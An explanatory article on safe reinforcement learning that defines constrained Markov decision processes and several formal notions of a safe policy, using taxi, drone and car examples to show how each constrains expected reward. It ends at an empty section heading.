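# Safe policies in reinforcement learning: how they are defined and whether safety costs expected reward

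## What does a reinforcement learning agent maximise, and what does a safety constraint add?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a number, such as points in a game or the fare for a completed taxi ride, that designers attach to what happens. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate requirement that the agent act safely. For example, a robot arm that learns to assemble widgets must not hit the people working beside it, and a self-driving taxi must not run into other cars. Such a requirement might lower the reward an agent can expect, and checking whether it does requires defining exactly what the agent maximises.

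Researchers model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, and for the taxi each state would describe its position, its speed and the surrounding traffic. $A$ is the set of actions, here steering, braking and accelerating. $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, which can account for uncertainty from icy roads and other drivers. $r(s,a)$ is the reward for that action in that state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the taxi got there.

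A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The taxi's policy might brake with certainty at a red light and toss a coin between two equally quick streets. The value of a policy from a starting state $s$ is its expected discounted return:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots \right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that the agent receives $t$ steps after starting from $s$ and following $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all randomness, both in the policy's choices and in what happens on the road. Because the value is an average, a single run can go much better or worse than the value suggests. For example, a reckless policy with a low value can still go a week without a crash. Averaging $V^\pi(s)$ over the possible starting states gives a single number, $J(\pi)$, and an optimal policy is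 one with the highest $J$. There may be several optimal policies, and policies with the same $J$ can differ in anything that the reward leaves out.

### The discount factor

A reward that arrives $t$ steps ahead enters the sum multiplied by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 a step later and 0.81 the step after that. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step for ever, and call the discounted total $G$. From the next step onward the agent faces the same stream again, shrunk by $\gamma$, so $G = 1 + \gamma G$, which gives

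$$G = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

An endless stream of rewards of 1 per step has a discounted sum of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Without discounting, the sum would be infinite for every policy that keeps earning 1 per step, so nobody could use it to rank those policies.

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is often called the effective horizon, because a reward of 1 per step discounted forever at $\gamma = 0.9$ is worth as much as ten undiscounted steps. Rewards beyond this horizon still count. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the total weight from step $t$ onward as $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the steps from step 10 onward carry about 3.5 of the total weight of 10. The same work uses "effective horizon" for the number of steps that hold all but a chosen small fraction of the weight, which is 44 steps at $\gamma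 = 0.9$ for a fraction of 1%. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* defines it as the point where half the weight has passed, between six and seven steps at the same $\gamma$, and uses "quasi-horizon" for a ratio that equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ under geometric discounting. For questions about lost reward, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the useful version because it is the largest return any policy can collect when rewards are at most 1 per step.

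The choice of $\gamma$ can decide whether a risky action is worth taking. A small example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has two branches. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which is higher than 10 when $\gamma$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. The example isn't about safety, but the −50 could represent the damage from a dangerous shortcut. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the gain counts for 25 and the damage for only 12.5, leaving a return of 12.5, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. Longer delays shrink the damage much further. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 1,000 for a crash fifty steps away lowers the return by only about 5.

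### Why designers state safety separately

Adding a penalty for accidents to the reward may not make an agent safe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test environments for safe learning, explains why with the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after the fines. OpenAI had already seen agents trained without constraints behave this way.

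In an invented example, a taxi earns 10 per trip. Careful driving completes 5 trips a day with no collisions, while reckless driving completes 8 trips with an average of 0.4 collisions a day. With a fine of $F$ per collision, careful driving earns 50 a day and reckless driving earns $80 - 0.4F$, so reckless driving earns more if the fine is below 75. If the fare doubles, the earnings become 100 and $160 - 0.4F$, and the fine must exceed 150 for careful driving to earn more. A fine of 100 is therefore enough to make the taxi drive carefully before the fare rise but not after it, even though nobody's view of collisions has changed.

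Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, that a designer who knows how safe an agent should be has no formula for setting the right penalty before training. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, while too severe a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything. They also object that a fixed penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not guarantee safety during training, which matters if the robot is learning on a real factory floor.

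Their remedy is to let the designer choose the acceptable collision rate and have the algorithm set the fine, which it can raise while the taxi crashes too often. The designer no longer has to guess the size of the fine before training.

Ray and his co-authors also argue that it is useful in itself to count safety signals, which this literature calls costs, separately from reward. A reward function for assembling widgets is of little use to an agent that must assemble something else, but a cost function that penalises hitting humans applies whatever the agent is building. Critics reply that a badly written cost function makes an agent unsafe just as a badly written reward function does, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and his co-authors accept that someone still has to get the costs right, and point out that methods for learning rewards from human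 data can learn costs too. They conjecture that safety rules are easier to learn and to transfer between tasks when they are separate from the reward, and their argument is plausible but unproven. The case against a single fixed fine is stronger because it needs only the arithmetic of the taxi example.

### A smaller set of policies

What a constraint does to the mathematics is simple. In the words of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, constraints "restrict the set of allowable policies". Write $\Pi$ for the set of all policies. Add to the MDP a cost function $c$, and let $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of that cost under policy $\pi$, computed exactly as the return is but with $c$ in place of $r$. Then choose a budget $d$, the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur. The policies left over are

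$$\Pi_C = \{\pi \in \Pi : J_c(\pi) \le d\},$$

and the agent's task is to find the policy in $\Pi_C$ with the highest $J$. An MDP with one or more such limits is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Recent work has kept this form. The authors of the current surveys use it, and the problem statement in *SGPC* (2026), a new training method, is again to find an optimal policy within a safe set.

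A safety constraint reduces the set of policies the agent may choose from, but leaves the states, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor unchanged. A penalty instead leaves every policy available and changes their returns. To measure how safety affects reward, one has to score the safe and unsafe policies with the same reward function, because a return with penalties deducted is not on the same scale as a return without them.

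In the taxi example, if each day is one decision and the budget is 0.1 expected collisions a day, the constraint rules out reckless driving, which has 0.4 expected collisions, and allows careful driving. It also allows a policy that drives recklessly on one day in four, chosen at random, because its expected collisions come to exactly 0.1. An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but in a finite CMDP an optimal policy may have to randomise between actions to meet its limits exactly, a result that Kushwaha and colleagues attribute to the mathematician Eitan Altman.

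Many people would refuse to call a taxi safe if it drives recklessly every fourth day. They object to limiting only expected costs, but there are other kinds of limit. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) contrasts limits on expected costs with stricter requirements on which states and actions a single run may contain. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, applies its condition to each state separately, requiring a function $h$ to satisfy $h(x) \le 0$. Each kind of limit allows a different set of policies, but they all restrict $\Pi$ to a smaller set.

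The size of the remaining set of policies also depends on the budget. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn benchmark designers that a loose budget may fail to keep the agent safe while it learns, and that a budget of zero or below may lead to very poor reward. A budget can also be so strict that no policy meets it, and then there is no best safe policy. The standard theory assumes that at least one policy meets the budget.

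### From queueing networks to robots

Constrained MDPs come from operations research, the mathematics of running systems such as networks and queues, and predate the concern with safe learning agents. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) traces them to work by Kallenberg, Ross, Beutler and Varadarajan in the 1980s, and *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* cites early uses by Lazar and by Hsiao and Lazar to maximise network throughput. The standard reference is Altman's 1999 monograph. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and optimises one of them subject to limits on the rest. These limits may have nothing to do with harm; one might, for example, cap the average power that a radio transmitter uses.

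Altman's theory reduces a small CMDP to a linear program, which computers solve routinely, provided that the transition probabilities are known. A walking robot has too many states for this, and its transition probabilities are unknown. By 2017 deep reinforcement learning, which represents the policy by a neural network, could handle tasks of that size, but it had no general method for respecting constraints. Achiam and colleagues introduced one, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Each CPO update considers only policies close to the current one, uses the current policy's experience to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost, and picks the change with the best estimated reward among those that appear to stay within budget. They used CPO to train networks with thousands of parameters on simulated robot locomotion. They also proved an upper bound on how far one update can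 exceed the budget, but the bound is loose because it contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, the square of the effective horizon, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Safety Gym followed in November 2019 with 18 environments in which simulated robots cross cluttered spaces, press buttons or push objects. Each environment gives the agent a reward for the task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, such as running into the clutter. Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the safety problem. They were surprised to find that CPO did poorly in these environments compared with simpler methods that adjust a penalty during training. The proposal has largely succeeded, and Kushwaha's survey calls the CMDP the prevalent formalism of recent years. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a chapter centred on the CMDP that also covers other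 ways to block or correct unsafe actions.

### Three comparisons

"Does safety lower reward?" sounds like one question, but people who ask it may be comparing quite different things.

One comparison is between the highest $J$ of any policy in $\Pi$ and the highest $J$ of any policy in the smaller set $\Pi_C$. The difference depends on the environment, the reward and the safety condition, but not on the method used to find either policy.

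Someone who asks whether safety reduces expected reward may instead be comparing any safe policy with any unsafe one, to find out whether safety alone determines which earns more. Neither policy has to be good at its job. For example, a taxi that never leaves the depot meets every limit on collisions, and one that hits a wall at the first junction breaks most of them.

Experimenters run one algorithm with a constraint and another without, stop both after a fixed amount of training, and compare the rewards the resulting policies earn. This does not ensure that either policy is the best in its set, so benchmark scores are evidence of how the best policy with the constraint compares to the best without it only to the extent that training came close to the optimum in both cases.

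## What counts as a safe policy?

The effect of safety on expected reward depends on how safety is defined. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common definitions. In all seven, the agent maximises the same expected return, and only the constraint differs.

A hypothetical delivery drone completes 99% of its flights without incident, each with a total cost of 0, and crashes on the other 1%, each with a total cost of 100. Some definitions count this drone as safe and others do not.

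### A budget for expected cost

The constrained MDP of the previous section limits the expected discounted total of a cost to a budget $d$:

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots \right] \le d.$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ of the action that the agent takes at step $t$. A simple cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 for every other step. Without discounting, $J_c$ is then the expected number of unsafe steps.

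Without discounting, the drone has an expected cost of $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, so it meets a budget of 1. A drone that never crashes but scrapes a wall on every flight, at a cost of 1 each time, has the same expected cost, so the two drones are equally safe under an expected-cost budget.

Defining safety by expected cost is reasonable for harms that add up and that people can tolerate in small amounts, such as wear on a gearbox or delays in a queue. The definition is popular partly because expected cost, as Wachi and his co-authors point out, has the same mathematical structure as expected return. If both use the same discount factor, an algorithm can add a multiple of the cost to the reward and treat the sum as an ordinary reward.

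The definition is much harder to defend for crashes. *SteinGate* (2026), a training method aimed at extreme costs, starts from the objection that a policy can stay within its budget by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose method uses an expected-cost limit, states that the limit does not keep every run within $d$. Rare catastrophes are also easy to miss in testing. With a 1% crash rate, a trial of 100 flights has a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of containing no crash, and the testers would then estimate the drone's expected cost at zero.

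In a claim that a policy is safe "with high probability", the probability may refer to chance in the learning process rather than to the chance of an accident. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* guarantees, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, that every policy the agent tries during learning meets the expected-cost limit. This does not mean that a drone following one of those policies will avoid crashing with that probability. How often it crashes depends on the limit and on the cost assigned to a crash.

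### Discounting a crash

Discounting makes a budget weaker still. Suppose that a second drone flies without end and has a 1% chance of crashing at each step. A crash costs 1 and ends the run. The drone is still flying at step $t$ with probability $0.99^t$, crashes there with probability 0.01, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the crash enters the total with weight $0.9^t$. The expected discounted cost is therefore

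$$J_c = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.01 \times (0.9 \times 0.99)^t = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.891} \approx 0.092.$$

This drone meets a budget of 0.1, even though it has a 63% chance of crashing in the first hundred steps. Without the discount factor, the sum would be $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$, because the drone is certain to crash eventually.

A third drone, which crashes on its first step with probability 9.2% and otherwise flies safely forever, has the same discounted cost as the one that is certain to crash. That cost, 0.092, combines how likely a crash is with how soon it comes. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses a risk measure that shows this explicitly. When the safety signal only records whether a violation has happened, and the policy does not randomise, the measure equals $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$, where $N$ is the step of the first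 violation. The paper proves that in a deterministic environment the measure is zero exactly when the policy never violates a constraint. Discounting is therefore harmless if the aim is zero risk, but it misleads a designer who allows some risk and reads the discounted figure as a probability.

The discounted figure of 0.092 can be read as a probability if the task has a random length. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) relates discounted sums to undiscounted sums over such tasks. If the drone's job has a 10% chance of ending after each step, the drone has a 9.2% chance of crashing before the job ends. A designer whose drones fly such short jobs can use the discounted figure directly, but $\gamma = 0.9$ is wrong for a drone that will fly for years.

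Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take the stricter view that failure probabilities should not be discounted if the aim is to ensure safety. They call a state safe under a policy if the undiscounted probability of ever reaching failure from it is at most a threshold $\theta$. A designer can still discount the reward, because cost and reward can have separate discount factors, as they do in Wachi's survey.

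### Staying in a safe set

Many people who worry about crashes want to know how likely a run is to go wrong at all. Paternain and his co-authors choose a set $\mathcal{S}_0$ of states in which the agent must remain, and call a policy $\pi$ $(1-\delta)$-safe if

$$P\left(\bigcap_{t \ge 0} \{s_t \in \mathcal{S}_0\} \,\middle|\, \pi\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The large symbol $\bigcap$ means "and", so the condition is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent stays in $\mathcal{S}_0$ at every step from step 0 onward. The first drone completes 99% of its flights, so it passes a 99% requirement but fails a 99.5% one, even though it meets an expected-cost budget of 1. The crash cost of 100 doesn't affect this result, because leaving the set counts the same however bad the crash is.

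A weaker condition, used in earlier work, applies to each step separately: $P(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_0 \mid \pi) \ge 1-\delta$ for every $t$. A robot with an independent 1% chance of being outside $\mathcal{S}_0$ at each step satisfies this condition at $\delta = 0.01$, but has only a 37% chance of staying inside for 100 steps.

A limit on the probability of leaving the safe set suits all-or-nothing failures that no agent can rule out completely. Paternain and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car in a city, where other drivers and pedestrians are too unpredictable to guarantee that no collision ever happens. A regulator can still specify how rare collisions must be. But a limit of one failure per thousand trips permits about a thousand failures in a million trips, and a critic may think that far too many. The definition also doesn't cover what happens after the agent leaves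 the set, so a run counts as one failure whether the agent returns at the next step or stays outside for an hour.

#### From which starting point?

The probability of failure also depends on where you start measuring. In *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023) study agents that must reach a target while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe set below a limit. They discuss an older counterexample, retold here as a road trip. From town $i$, the traveller has an even chance of ending up on a road with a 20% risk of disaster or arriving at a junction $j$. At the junction, route $a$ has a 5% risk and an expense of 20, and route $b$ has a 10% risk and an expense of 10. The limit on risk is 12.5%.

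A traveller who starts at the junction may take the cheaper route $b$, since its 10% risk is below the limit. For a traveller who starts in town $i$ and plans to take $b$, the total risk is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, which is too high. Planning to take $a$ instead lowers it to exactly 0.125, which is allowed. So even though both travellers face the same roads at the junction, only the one who started there may take $b$. The total for the traveller from $i$ includes a danger that has already passed by the time they reach the junction.

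Lee and his co-authors require the agent to respect the limit from every state, which might avoid this problem, but they found a different one. In their example, which has only two non-terminal states, a risky action meets the limit if the agent acts cautiously afterwards but breaks it if the agent takes that action every time. A simple learning algorithm therefore switches endlessly between adopting the action and dropping it, because the action becomes unsafe once adopted and safe again once dropped.

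### Safe now, doomed later

A state can satisfy every safety constraint and still leave the agent no way to avoid a later violation. For example, suppose a car is driving toward a wall on a track divided into cells. At each step the driver can raise or lower the speed by one or keep it the same, and the car then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. It crashes when its distance to the wall reaches zero. At a distance of 5 and a speed of 4, the car has not crashed, so it still satisfies the safety constraint. But even if the driver brakes as hard as possible, the speed falls to 3 and the distance to 2, then the speed falls to 2 and the car hits the wall.

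From speed $v$, the car needs $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ cells to stop. At speed 4 it needs 6, so it must be at least 7 cells from the wall.

Hao and his co-authors separate the two ideas with two sets. Their safe set contains every state $x$ that satisfies all the constraints at present, which they write as $g_i(x) \le 0$ for each constraint $i$. The feasible set of a policy $\pi$ is smaller:

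$$\mathcal{X}^{\pi}_{\text{feas}} = \{x : \Pr\nolimits_\pi(x_t \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t \mid x_0 = x) = 1\}.$$

It contains the states from which an agent following $\pi$ is certain to stay safe forever. The set depends on both the policy and the track. If the driver always brakes, it contains every state with enough room to stop. If the driver never changes speed, it contains only the states in which the car is parked, since any moving car eventually reaches the wall.

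Hao and his co-authors call a policy feasible if this set is not empty. On its own, this is a very weak requirement. Even the driver who never brakes meets it, because of the parked cars. Anyone who wants to rely on a policy also needs to know that its feasible set contains the states where the agent will start.

An agent can get trapped in a state that is not itself a failure. In 2012 work mentioned in Wachi's survey, Moldovan and Abbeel require an agent to be able to return to its safe starting state. A rover that drives into a crater it cannot climb out of breaks this rule even if it is undamaged.

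### Hard safety

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, build the idea of persistent safety into the environment itself. They define a safety-critical MDP as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma, \mathcal{F})$, which is an ordinary MDP plus a failure set $\mathcal{F}$, the states that the agent must never enter. A margin function $g$, for example one based on the distance to the wall, marks them out as the states where $g(s) < 0$. The agent maximises its expected discounted return subject to

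$$\Pr[s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t \mid s_0 = s] = 1.$$

This condition requires the probability of failure to be zero. The first drone does not meet it, and would not meet it even if it crashed on only one flight in a billion.

Oh and his co-authors use controlled-invariant sets to determine which policies qualify. A set $\Omega$ of states is controlled-invariant if the agent, starting anywhere in $\Omega$, can always choose actions that keep it in $\Omega$. They write $\Omega^*$ for the largest such set that contains no failure state. In a model with finitely many states and actions, one can find $\Omega^*$ by first deleting the failure states. One then deletes every state in which every available action has some chance of leading to a deleted state, and repeats this step until it deletes nothing.

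On the car's track, the first round after the crash states are removed eliminates the state with distance 2 and speed 3, where even braking takes the car into the wall. The next round eliminates distance 5 and speed 4, because braking there leads to the state just eliminated. At the end, every state with a distance of more than $v(v-1)/2$ cells remains, where $v$ is the speed.

The safe actions in a state $s$ of $\Omega^*$ are those after which every possible next state is also in $\Omega^*$:

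$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a \in \mathcal{A} : \text{supp}\, P(\cdot \mid s,a) \subseteq \Omega^*\}.$$

Here "supp", short for support, is the set of next states that can occur. At speed 4 and a distance of 7, the only safe action is to brake. At a distance of 12, the driver may brake or hold the speed, but accelerating would leave the car at speed 5 with 7 cells of room when it needs more than 10. A policy is admissible if it only chooses safe actions while in $\Omega^*$. Oh and his co-authors prove that the admissible policies form the largest set that guarantees permanent safety for an agent starting in $\Omega^*$, so the definition is no stricter than it needs to be. They use this definition to study safety filters, which replace unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. How these filters affect reward is a separate question.

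This definition suits failures that are unacceptable however rarely they happen, in settings where engineers can put a limit on the disturbances a system might face. Oh and his co-authors connect it to the operational design domain, an engineering term for the conditions under which a system must never suffer a specified kind of failure. The guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed limit. If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, even with tiny probability, every action in every state may carry some risk of a crash. Then $\Omega^*$ is empty and no policy is safe. Oh and his co-authors assume that it is not empty, and argue that designers of real systems often plan for disturbances that are unknown but bounded.

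A critic can also object that hard safety rules out only failure itself. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only collisions, a car that repeatedly passes within centimeters of cyclists without hitting them counts as safe.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

Between the average run and the absolute guarantee there are definitions that concentrate on bad runs. Let $C$ be the total cost of one run. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level $\alpha$ is the mean of $C$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, and the safety condition is $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes this as a replacement for expected cost within a constrained MDP, made to account for rare extreme events. A standard formula for it is

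$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \eta,\, 0)\big]\right\},$$

where the best $\eta$ is a cost level at which the worst fraction $\alpha$ begins. Some authors label the same quantity by $1-\alpha$ and speak of CVaR at 95% where the formula has $\alpha = 0.05$.

The worst 5% of the first drone's flights are the 1% that crash and another 4% with zero cost, so their mean cost is $(0.01 \times 100 + 0.04 \times 0)/0.05 = 20$. The formula gives the same answer with $\eta = 0$. The drone therefore has a CVaR of 20 and breaks any tail limit below that, although its expected cost is only 1. The drone that scrapes a wall on every flight also has an expected cost of 1, so an expected-cost budget can't distinguish the two policies, but its CVaR is 1 at every level because all its flights are alike.

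*SteinGate* uses a more general version that limits $\mathbb{E}[h(C)]$, the expected value of a smooth function $h$ of the total cost. The choice of $h$ determines which part of the range of costs matters most. For example, $h(C) = C^2$ gives the wall-scraping drone a risk of 1 and the crashing drone a risk of 100.

Tail limits suit harms that vary in size, such as financial losses, where the severity of bad runs matters. But they average within the tail. A drone with a 0.1% chance of a disaster with a cost of 1,000 has the same CVaR of 20 at the 5% level as the drone with a 1% chance of a crash with a cost of 100. Someone who wants disasters of that size to be especially rare has to choose a smaller $\alpha$ or a steeper $h$.

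### Nondestructive policies

Berdoz and Wattenhofer, in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, define safety without any separate cost signal. They consider an agent that makes decisions for a whole society, such as setting tax rates. The reward at each step is a measure of social welfare that combines the satisfaction of all the members, and $\mathcal{W}^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted total of that welfare from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. Given a number $\omega$ between the lowest and highest possible values of $\mathcal{W}$, and a $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1, a policy $\pi$ is $\delta$-$\omega$-safe if, for any current state $s$, the inequality

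$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\sup_{\pi'} \mathcal{W}^{\pi'}(s')\right] \ge \omega$$

holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for any action $a$ such that $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$.

The term $\sup_{\pi'} \mathcal{W}^{\pi'}(s')$ is the most welfare that any policy could obtain from the next state $s'$. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a state destructive if this maximum is below $\omega$, although the state may bring high satisfaction in the short run. A safe policy takes only actions for which the maximum, averaged over the possible next states, is at least $\omega$. In their method, $\delta$ allows for errors in this judgment, because the agent estimates future welfare from an imperfect model of society and a random sample of people's opinions.

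This definition suits decisions that are hard to reverse, because it protects future options without requiring anyone to list every possible disaster in advance. Like the feasible set of a policy, it depends on where an action can lead. But a nondestructive policy can be bad despite its name, because the definition requires only that some policy could still do well after each action, not that the agent follow that policy. For example, a government can satisfy the definition while making its citizens miserable every year, as long as recovery always remains possible, even if the government never attempts it.

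Because the definition averages over next states, an action can count as safe even if it sometimes leads to a destructive state. Suppose the best future after a normal flight of the first drone is worth 200, and after a crash 100. The average is $0.99 \times 200 + 0.01 \times 100 = 199$, so flying is safe at $\omega = 150$, although every crash leads to a destructive state. Critics of expected-cost budgets object to the same kind of averaging.

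Berdoz and Wattenhofer also show how to make any existing policy safe in their sense by removing actions. Their method estimates each action's immediate welfare plus its discounted future welfare and keeps only the actions whose estimated total is at least $U_{\max} + \gamma\omega + \alpha$. The margin $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of CVaR) covers errors in the estimate. Welfare in a single step is at most $U_{\max}$, so if the true total is at least $U_{\max} + \gamma\omega$, the future welfare must be at least $\omega$ before discounting. A less accurate model of society requires a larger margin, which leaves fewer actions.

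Eventually the policy stops acting at all. It then satisfies the definition trivially, because the condition applies only to actions that the policy might take. Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that such a policy is useless, but note that society is with high probability not in a destructive state when the policy stops. This is little reassurance if a society without a government later drifts into such a state.

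### Which definitions imply which

Wachi and his co-authors work out how several of these conditions relate. They say that one formulation can be transformed into another if every constraint of the first kind has a counterpart of the second kind that allows exactly the same policies. If the counterpart allows some of those policies and no others, they call it a conservative approximation.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, for instance, is a conservative approximation of a limit on the probability of leaving the safe set. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

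$$P(\text{unsafe at some step}) \le \sum_{t} P(\text{unsafe at step } t) = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, the probability of ever being unsafe is also at most $\delta$. This helps because reinforcement learning algorithms handle sums over time well but have no direct way to handle that probability. The converse is false. Suppose a robot leaves the safe region on one run in 200 and stays outside for ten steps. Its probability of being unsafe is 0.5%, which meets a 1% limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps per run is 0.05, five times a limit of 0.01.

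Discounting weakens this link. Paternain and his co-authors show that a limit on the discounted number of unsafe steps guarantees $(1-\delta)$-safety only up to a chosen time $T$, and only if the limit is at most $\gamma^T\delta$, because an unsafe step at time $T$ adds only $\gamma^T$ to the total. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a guarantee for a thousand steps needs a limit of about 0.0000004. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same approach to humanoid and flying robots. It shows that for a task of fixed length, a limit on the discounted sum can miss the probability target by an amount roughly proportional to $\delta T(1-\gamma)$ unless the designer tightens the limit.

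A limit on total cost can also become a limit on each step, if the agent keeps track of its remaining budget. Suppose that the total cost of a run must never exceed 10, with probability one and without discounting. An agent that has incurred 3 and then 4 has 3 left, so the next step may cost at most 3. Wachi and his co-authors prove that these step-by-step limits allow exactly the same policies as the limit on the total. With discounting, the remaining budget $\eta_t$ changes by the rule

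$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

so a budget that the agent does not use grows. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an unused budget of 0.1 grows to just over 1 by step 22. A crash that costs 1 is forbidden before then and permitted afterwards, even if it is certain to happen. "With probability one" sounds as strict as hard safety, and yet a discounted budget of this kind allows a guaranteed crash.

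The survey similarly claims that an expected-cost budget can be transformed into limits on the expected cost of each step. The algebra is right, but the limit at each step is the expected remaining budget, which depends on how the policy has behaved so far. A designer therefore cannot write down the limits before choosing a policy, which limits the result's practical use.

The mean of the worst outcomes is never below the overall mean, so a policy with $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ also has an expected cost of at most $d$. If costs are never negative, CVaR is also at most the expected cost divided by $\alpha$. The first drone has an expected cost of 1, so its CVaR at the 5% level can be at most $1/0.05 = 20$, and it is exactly 20. An expected-cost budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 1 at the 5% level, though it may exclude some policies that also meet that CVaR limit.

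A policy that meets the hard-safety condition is $(1-\delta)$-safe for every $\delta$, and if only failures carry a cost, it meets every budget of zero or more. Oh and his co-authors describe their problem as the limiting case of a constrained MDP in which the budget is zero. How strict a larger budget is depends on its size relative to the cost of a single failure. If every crash costs 100 and nothing else costs anything, an undiscounted budget of 1 permits crashes on up to 1% of flights, and a budget of 0.5 enforces the 99.5% requirement, which the first drone failed to meet.

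No such conversion exists for nondestructive policies in general, because their definition depends on future welfare, while the other definitions depend on costs or failure states. For example, a crash may violate hard safety but not be destructive if society recovers within a week. A tax policy that slowly ruins an economy can be destructive even if it never enters a specified failure set.

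## Can a safe policy earn more than an unsafe one?

However safety is defined, every safe policy is also available to an agent with no safety condition. The best safe policy therefore cannot earn more expected reward than the best policy overall.

To prove it, let $\pi_C$ be a policy with the highest return in the safe set $\Pi_C$. Since $\pi_C$ also belongs to $\Pi$, the set of all policies, the highest return in $\Pi$ is at least $J(\pi_C)$:

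$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J(\pi) = J(\pi_C) \le \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

The left side is the safe optimum and the right side is the unrestricted optimum. The right side minus the left is the expected reward lost by requiring safety, and the inequality shows that this loss is never negative. The proof doesn't depend on how safety is defined. It works for expected-cost budgets, hard safety and tail limits, and it would also work for a rule unrelated to safety, such as allowing the taxi to turn only left.

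It does assume that a best safe policy exists. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show why one does in a finite CMDP that has at least one safe policy. They describe each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each pair of state and action, known as its occupancy measure:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\, p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots \right].$$

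Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The return is then a weighted sum, $J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and the expected cost has the same form. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces that includes its boundary. A budget cuts off part of the polytope along a flat plane, and a weighted sum reaches a maximum somewhere on what is left. In problems where no policy reaches a maximum, the inequality still holds with the supremum, the smallest number that no return exceeds, in place of the maximum.

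### Other starting points and tighter limits

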